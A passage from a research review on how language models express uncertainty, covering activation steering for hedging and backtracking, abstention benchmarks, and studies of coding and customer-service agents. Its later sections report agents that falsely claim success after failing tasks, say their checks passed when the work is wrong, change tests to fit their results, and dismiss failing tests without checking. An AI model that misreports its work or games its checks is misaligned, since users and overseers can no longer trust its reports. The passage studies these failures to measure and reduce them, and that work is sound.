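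The method also relies on sampling several answers to each question. A version that uses less compute estimated both kinds of uncertainty from the model's activations before the model answered, but it reduced confident errors on TriviaQA only to 22.3%. On PopQA, it raised the average doubt expressed in correct answers from 0.17 to 0.39, so many of the new hedges were probably needless. Neither version is likely to add doubt when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

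### Ambiguous questions and invented names

Itai and colleagues built separate activation directions for two reasons to abstain. They derived one from ambiguous questions, which lacked a detail or used a name with several meanings, and the other from questions about invented people, places and works. They used 64 pairs of questions for each direction and tested Qwen3-4B on another 128 pairs.

Adding either direction at some of the middle layers made the model abstain more often on the questions it should have declined, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. For example, one question was when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The unsteered model confidently answered 1940, but with the ambiguity direction added, it replied with a question about which bill the user meant.

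Adding the directions also increased abstention on clear questions and on questions about real people and works. Doubling the steering strength made more than 10% of responses collapse, for instance into repeated tokens. Steering at early layers often did the same at the original strength. The judge recorded only whether the model abstained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining answers became more accurate.

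Random directions had no clear effect, so the particular direction matters, but what it represents is less certain. A direction built from invented names may track whether a name looks unfamiliar, rather than whether the model knows a real person's birthday. The test questions came from the same procedure as the questions used to build the directions, so they can't show which explanation is right.

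Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, found only weak effects from steering. They built directions from ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites of them. Adding these directions changed models' judgements of whether a sentence was ambiguous, more so for sentences that were. But it improved calibration only sporadically across models and question sets. It could also create false doubt. One steered model judged a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth date to be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, although the word "current" specifies which one.

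A direction can also come from lists of words rather than contrasting questions. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) listed words for doubt and certainty, then calculated which changes in activation make the model more likely to produce each word later. Subtracting the changes for certainty words from those for doubt words gave four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. In their examples, adding one of these directions could make Qwen3.5 27B hesitate even over simple questions, which shows that the method can control hedging but not that it improves it.

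The same directions look more useful for measuring uncertainty than for adding it. In three reasoning models, the alignment of activations with the four directions at the end of reasoning separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 among responses of similar length. Response length scored 0.52 to 0.53 for those responses. Combining the alignment with the uncertainty in the models' token probabilities raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.71.

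This measure needs no graded answers, which helps it transfer between benchmarks. Linear and small neural-network probes trained on graded answers did better on the benchmarks they were trained on, but their average AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.22 on other benchmarks. An operator could apply a threshold to either kind of measure outside the model, without steering it.

### Confidence and backtracking

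*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a confidence direction also affects checking. The study used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. Between 84% and 89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping.

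At each proposal, the researchers added a line asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9 and calculated the expected value from the probabilities of the digits. To get a confidence direction, they subtracted the average activation for 100 low-confidence proposals from the average for 100 high-confidence ones. They built a commitment direction by comparing final proposals with earlier ones.

Next, they removed the confidence question and added or subtracted each direction at the last token of a proposed answer. They measured the chance that the next token was a backtracking word, such as "Wait" or "But". Without steering, a backtracking word followed at least half of the earlier proposed answers and about 2% or less of the final ones. The table shows the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction.

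| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, even though it came from the model's replies to a separate question. The commitment direction largely failed to change the confidence score. The confidence scale stops at 9, so no direction can raise an already high score by much. But scores had plenty of room to fall, and the commitment direction lowered them only 6% to 19% as much as the confidence direction did.

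The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For Olmo, the confidence direction corresponded to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The negative end of the commitment direction corresponded to words such as "But" and "However". The confidence direction also had its largest effect on backtracking at earlier layers. One explanation is that confidence influences whether the model backtracks, while the commitment direction mostly changes the words that begin the backtracking. That would explain why the transfer works only one way.

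Cheng and colleagues then kept steering for the rest of the response, starting from one of the earlier proposals. Adding confidence removed 4.2 further proposals and 1,323 tokens on average, while subtracting it added 4.8 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it steady. Most responses never considered a second answer, so most of the removed checks would probably have confirmed the first one. The extra checks added by subtracting confidence seem to have corrected few errors on balance.

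In normal use, an operator doesn't know in advance where a model will propose an answer, so the researchers also steered with a small, fixed strength, either from the start or after 5,000 tokens. The table shows average changes across the five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, from the start | Length, from the start | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens | Length, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
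| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 points | −15.2% | −0.7 points | −7.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.4 points | −8.4% | +0.4 points | −3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | −1.2 points | −20.0% | −0.7 points | −10.4% |

Accuracy losses were larger on hard problems than on average. On a 2026 mathematics competition, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start, but only to 79.2% with delayed steering. Delaying steering did not help the distilled model, whose accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with immediate steering and to 58.3% with delayed steering. Adding confidence seems to remove useful checks along with redundant ones.

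Models also stop for reasons other than confidence. Some responses ended with a remark that enough time had passed and the model would go with its current answer. Without steering, alignment with the confidence direction predicted whether Olmo and Qwen would stop after a proposal, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64, but not whether the distilled model would. Only Olmo and Qwen had been through RL with checkable rewards, so RL may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but three models are too few to establish that.

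### What reasoning training reuses

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined where backtracking comes from by comparing Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model fine-tuned to reason.

They ran both models on the same reasoning, written by the fine-tuned model, and used GPT-4o to mark where that reasoning backtracked. The most effective directions came from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before those points, usually around the start of the previous sentence. At layer 10, the directions from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

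Adding the original model's direction to the fine-tuned model made it write words such as "Wait" much more often, and worked about as well as adding the fine-tuned model's own direction. Neither direction made the original model backtrack.

The direction from the original model did not directly raise the probability of "Wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the fine-tuned model responds to by backtracking. Fine-tuning therefore appears to have connected an existing internal signal to a new behaviour. This may help explain why Gandhi and colleagues needed only brief fine-tuning to give Llama checking habits that RL could then strengthen.

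Ward and colleagues found only part of the mechanism, and in only one pair of models. The direction was often active when no backtracking followed, and the fine-tuned model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Random noise also increased the use of "Wait", though far less than the direction did.

### Why the same push has different effects

A steering direction that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. Steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

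Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs of prompts give differences of (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their average is (3.5, 3.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each. If the differences are instead (5, 0) and (−3, 4), their average is (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each. Adding that average shifts the model's activations in a direction that matches neither difference well.

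Steering also worked better when the activations for the two behaviours were clearly separated along the direction. Poor separation may be one reason ambiguity is hard to steer. In tests by Itai and colleagues, activations for real and invented names separated clearly in the middle layers, but those for clear and ambiguous questions did not.

Changing the prompts used to build the direction did not reliably fix the problem. Seven types of prompt gave directions with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but these directions performed similarly on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), used the same model and questions and argued that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that a model does not represent along a single line.

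These tests used an older model and two-choice questions, so the one-third failure rate may not apply to hedging in current models. But they show why an operator needs to check individual answers as well as the average amount of hedging.

### Steering compared with prompting

To reproduce the uneven effect that a prompt has on different tokens, Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the fixed strength α with

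α × max(0, w · h + b),

where h is the activation at the current token. They trained w, b and the direction itself to match the activations that a successful prompt produced. The strength can then be large at one token and zero at the next.

The experiments used two sets of tests from 2025. AxBench scores answers from 0 to 2 based on how well they express a given concept, how fluent they are and how well they fit the question. The persona tests measure how strongly a model shows an evil, flattering or hallucinating character, on a scale from 0 to 100. The persona scores below compare methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved.

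| Test and model | Difference of averages, one layer | Trained directions, every layer, fixed strength | Trained directions, every layer, varying strength | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Persona, Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Persona, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
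| Persona, Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Prompting easily beat the simple method used in most of the hedging and checking experiments. Training the directions and applying them at every layer closed most of the gap. Varying the steering strength by token usually improved results a little further, and it helped much more when the researchers steered only one layer. On the smaller Gemma model, steering beat prompting, but its answers were less relevant.

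Combining prompting with steering can also work. Gemma 2 9B followed formatting instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone and 93.1% with a prompt and steering, with almost no loss of coherence.

These tests measure how strongly a trait appears, not whether it appears at the right time, so a direction that made every answer sound hesitant could score well. The hallucination results also show only how well each method can produce hallucination. They don't establish that pushing in the opposite direction would prevent it.

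Cheng and colleagues made a closer comparison for checking by either adding a confident sentence after a proposed answer or steering the model's activations at the answer's last token. The added sentence more often made the model finish within 128 tokens, but steering did more to suppress an immediate "Wait" or "But". Steering also worked better than writing doubt into the text at keeping the model reasoning after its final proposed answer.

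### Using directions during training

Steering affects a model only while it is applied. A developer can instead use directions to guide fine-tuning, so that the effect stays in the weights. Most practical work with directions has targeted behaviours such as refusal, flattery or hallucination, but Nikas and colleagues used their ambiguity directions to improve calibration.

Their method, DART, trains a LoRA adapter on questions with known answers. For each example, it minimises

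(1 − λ) × L + λ × ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖².

L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, h₀ is the original model's activation at the chosen layer, and h is the activation during training. P keeps the part of a change in activation that lies along the ambiguity directions, and I − P keeps the rest. If the only ambiguity direction were (0.6, 0.8), the penalty would be 0 for a change of (3, 4) and 25 for a change of (4, −3).

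The weight λ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. When that probability is low, training focuses on raising it. As it rises, the focus shifts toward limiting changes outside the ambiguity directions.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. F1 measures how closely the answers' wording matches the reference answers.

| Method | Calibration error | F1 |
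|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 92% of DART's reduction in calibration error and gave better answers. The ambiguity directions contributed to DART's reduction, since random directions gave a higher error. On multiple-choice questions, DART had lower calibration error than ordinary LoRA across models of different sizes.

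All these figures are based on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The improvements were generally smaller when models stated their confidence as a number, which is the form a user would see.

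## What released models and coding agents do

Most of the experiments so far used small open models and short questions. Released models are usually larger, and people give them longer jobs, so observing them shows whether the same problems appear in practice. Causes are much harder to identify by observation than by experiment, because two released models can differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning and rewards, and developers rarely disclose which difference changed the behaviour.

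### Abstaining on factual questions

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, using figures from the GPT-5 system card, the report OpenAI published about that model. The last two columns can be calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% |

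If o4-mini had abstained at random until it answered only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% of all questions right, compared with 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. The newer model therefore seems to choose when to abstain better than chance, assuming the two models know about the same amount, which can't be determined from these figures. Under the scoring rule with threshold t, GPT-5-thinking-mini does better whenever t is above about 0.04. But it still answers too often for a cautious user. At t = 0.5 it scores 0.48, slightly less than it would get by abstaining on every question.

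Kalai and colleagues don't say whether SFT, a reward that penalises errors, or some other change in training produced the abstentions.

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right.

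Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs the benchmark, publishes current results on its page *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 because of its high accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and abstained or answered partially on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, meaning that when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains or answers partially.

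Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Three configurations of Fable 5.2 hold the top scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon scored at most 64. Given its hallucination rate, its accuracy was at most about 65%, and it left at least a third of the questions without a full answer. Some users would prefer this. For a doctor checking a dose, a blank may be much less harmful than an error.

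A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model hardly ever answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current page, at 8%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found that another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate of all, at 1%.

Greater knowledge also explains much of the recent progress. In spring 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 57%, for GPT-5.5. Before a revision in October 2026 removed the easiest questions, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43, which implies that it answered 24% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 73%. Fable 5.2 improved on both counts, on harder questions. Some of that improvement may come from better abstention, but the gain in accuracy is easier to see.

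### Questions that nobody could answer

A model can also face a question that can't be answered. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight, the model can't work out the dose, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions left out a necessary detail, some rested on a false premise, and some had no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. A caveat or a partial answer could count as abstaining.

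These results come closer than most observations to isolating the effect of training, because the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. They compared s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, which reasoning training emphasises. In one example, s1.1 made up information missing from a problem and then solved it.

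Both of these reasoning models learned by SFT on written-out reasoning, so the 24% drop isn't evidence about RL. To see the effect of RL, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose developers released the model after each stage of training. SFT and then training on preference data, which marks one response as better than another, mostly increased abstention, though SFT sharply reduced it on questions with a missing detail. A final stage of RL, which rewarded answers that a program judged correct, reduced abstention, as expected from the earlier argument about right-or-wrong rewards.

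When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

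A system prompt that described when to abstain recovered some of the loss. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them abstain much more on answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes how the models reason about uncertainty.

Model size made almost no difference to abstention in these tests, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The automatic judge's abstention labels matched human labels only 88% of the time.

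### Twenty requests in a row

Coding agents can check their work by running it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested whether agents do this well enough to work unattended. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded its work on every request, but the agent never saw the results.

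Ten models tried each chain eight times. They completed about 95% of requests when the earlier code was known to be correct, but their final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of chains.

Much of that drop occurs because the chance of at least one failure grows with each request. An agent with an independent 5% chance of failing each request will get through 20 of them without a failure only 36% of the time. The agents got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test, which is close to that 36%. The higher figure of 51% includes chains that the agent repaired before the end.

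The table gives the better evidence that mistakes spread. It shows how often a request succeeded, depending on how many earlier requests were still failing. The last two columns show the share of newly broken tests that the agent repaired at the next step, the first without feedback and the second after a message that verification had failed.

| Model | Chains completed | Request succeeds, no earlier failure | One failure | Three or more | Repaired, no message | Repaired, one message |
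|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 78.1% | 30.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 95.8% | 92.2% | 61.1% | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 69.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 93.3% | 88.2% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 15.7% | 49.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 16.2% | 48.8% |
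| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3% | 93.7% | 86.1% | 70.3% | 17.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2% | 92.3% | 87.0% | 69.9% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 66.5% | 22.4% | 35.8% |

On average, the failure rate rose from about 7% with no earlier failure to 12% with one and 26% with three or more. Hard requests tend to come together, which could explain some of this rise, so Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents the same requests on the developers' own code. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower there than on code with an undetected mistake. When the agents' code had passed the hidden tests, the failure rate was only about one point higher than on human code, so the general quality of the agents' code does not explain the gap.

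The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. For nine of the ten models, the most common mistake was breaking something unrelated to the request, which a test of the new feature won't reveal.

A second agent did little better as a reviewer. Each model judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them right and half wrong, and the verdicts were correct 53% of the time. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. Even the best reviewer accepted right implementations only 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones. An acceptance from a lenient model therefore raised the odds that the code was right by a factor of at most about 1.2, close to the factor for the lenient checker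 in the earlier example. The test was hard because the agents that wrote the faulty code had already submitted it as finished.

### One message from outside

After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent that verification had failed, without saying what was wrong, and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. For seven of the ten models, the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero. Starting again on the same code without the message didn't help, so the gain came from the information rather than the extra attempt.

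After the agent repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been right from the start. But most mistakes survived the single repair attempt, and the repairs sometimes broke other things. The share of chains in which a working test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Adding detail to the message helped more than repeating it. When GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 received the bare message for up to eight rounds, the share of mistakes they repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with most of the gain in the first four rounds. A single message that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message.

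Coding agents also break correct work much less often than the early models that reviewed their answers without an answer key. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain.

In practice the message must come from someone who notices the failure, and a user who tries the program will miss some faults that hidden tests catch. The chains use only Python, and many of the projects are small. Language models wrote and audited the requests with no human review, so unclear requests may have caused some of the misses.

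### Reporting success after a failure

When an agent finishes a job, the user relies on its closing message to decide whether to trust the work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied how often that message is wrong in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models. In a typical false report, the agent says it has processed a refund, but the database contains none.

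The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks and falsely reported success in 616 of them, or 36% of failures and 6% of all conversations. The share of failures reported as successes depended heavily on the model, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model is trained to reason, but it tended to use its reasoning to justify why the action should have worked instead of looking up whether it had.

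The setting seemed to matter even more. False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the device. The customer's checks may have forced the agent to notice its failures. But telecom is the only setting in the data with such checks, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

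In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate apps for email, shopping and payments and record "success" or "fail" in a database at the end of each task. They recorded success in 75.8% of the failed tasks that Advani analysed. The AppWorld models are much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out agents that never recorded a failure or that stopped without recording anything.

Language models were also poor at spotting false reports. The best AUROC for separating false success from real success in customer service was 0.64, across five judge models and several prompts. The judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false reports, compared with 13% for the best judge. But its AUROC fell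 to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

False confidence is just as common in programming. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 150 tasks that involved repairing or building mods (add-ons for existing games). The agents could read and edit the code but couldn't run the game. In 432 of the 617 failed attempts (70%), the agent submitted the work as complete, and in at least 191 it stated in its final message that its own checks had passed or that it had verified the work.

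| Model | Unsuccessful attempts | Submitted as complete | Claimed that checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 43 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 57 | 33 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 76 | 74 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83 | 72 | 28 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 113 | 88 | 18 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 116 | 15 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 125 | 83 | 69 |

The two strongest models failed least often but submitted nearly all of their failures as complete. GLM 5.3 Flash looks more honest, but it had left the code unchanged in 70 of its 116 failures. An agent without access to the game could have hedged usefully by saying that it had not tested the mod in the game.

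### Too few checks or the wrong ones

The data on current agents mostly suggest that they run the wrong checks rather than too few. The strongest evidence comes from *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had ten agents extend software features, each over 2 to 10 stages. Each agent kept the same conversation throughout and, as in BOBA, received no outside feedback. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features.

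The agents often checked their work, and in 73.8% of stages the last test they ran passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages in which the agent's last test failed. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task gives a similar gap of five points. By the measure used for reviewers above, a passing self-test multiplied the odds that the work was correct by only 1.1.

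Stages passed more often when the agent's checks covered every requirement in the request (54.9%) than when they covered only some (42.1%). But Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the code failed even though the checks covered every requirement, the agent's last test passed and no earlier mistake interfered. In more than half of these, the agent had misread the request or used the wrong logic. In a sample of 60 such failures, the specifications had stated or implied the behaviour that the agent got wrong in 46 cases, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

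In GameSWE, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a mod for the game Balatro that adds new cards only if a certain component is a function. In the real game, that component is a table that can be called like a function, so none of the cards appeared. Tests built on the same wrong assumption would all have passed.

Agents also almost never recheck their earlier work. After a failed stage in FeatureArc, the agent missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. It noticed the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them, so noticing errors was harder than repairing them. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its actions on tests whether or not the previous stage had failed.

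Agents sometimes ignore a check that correctly detects a problem. The agent's last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of those it said the failure was unrelated or existed before its changes. It had run the same test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23 of these stages. Some of these explanations were probably right, since nearly half of the stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests.

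Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, classified the faulty checks. They collected 249 engineering simulation programs that failed independent tests after agents submitted them. Language models sorted the failures, and one failure could fall into several categories.

| What was wrong with the agent's checks | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| They left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
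| They tested only general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| They shared an error with the program | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test to fit the result | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% |
| They tolerated errors too large to be acceptable | 4.4% |

The first category could count as too few checks, but more checks of the same kind would not have helped. One agent tested its program only on a perfect cube. The program failed on a distorted shape, and the agent needed one different test to catch that. This fits the earlier experiment, in which telling agents to write more test files didn't significantly change how many issues they solved.

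Weaker models sometimes check their work too little. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models each build the same small web service 15 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Telling a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash to run its program could help, but the current agents in BOBA and FeatureArc already test their work.

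Writing good tests is also a different skill from writing good code. When the models in Hamdi and colleagues' study did each in a single response, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra was nearly as good at programming (82.4%) and much better at testing (82.6%).

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between the two models. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the specification without seeing the source code, reported problems and decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Fable 5.1 as the tester, the estimated chance of getting three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. When each model worked alone in a single response and couldn't run code, the estimate was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The researchers didn't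 test either model alone with the ability to run and revise its code, so the separate tester may account for only part of the gain.

Two differences may explain why this tester succeeded while the reviewers in BOBA performed near chance. The tester could send the program back many times and keep its tests between versions, whereas the BOBA reviewers gave a single verdict on finished code. The tester could also get expected results from physics, which don't depend on how anyone interprets a request. In one case, it moved the whole boundary of an object by the same amount, which should move every point inside equally. One point ended up in the wrong place, and the programmer traced the fault to an incorrect derivative that its own checks had missed.
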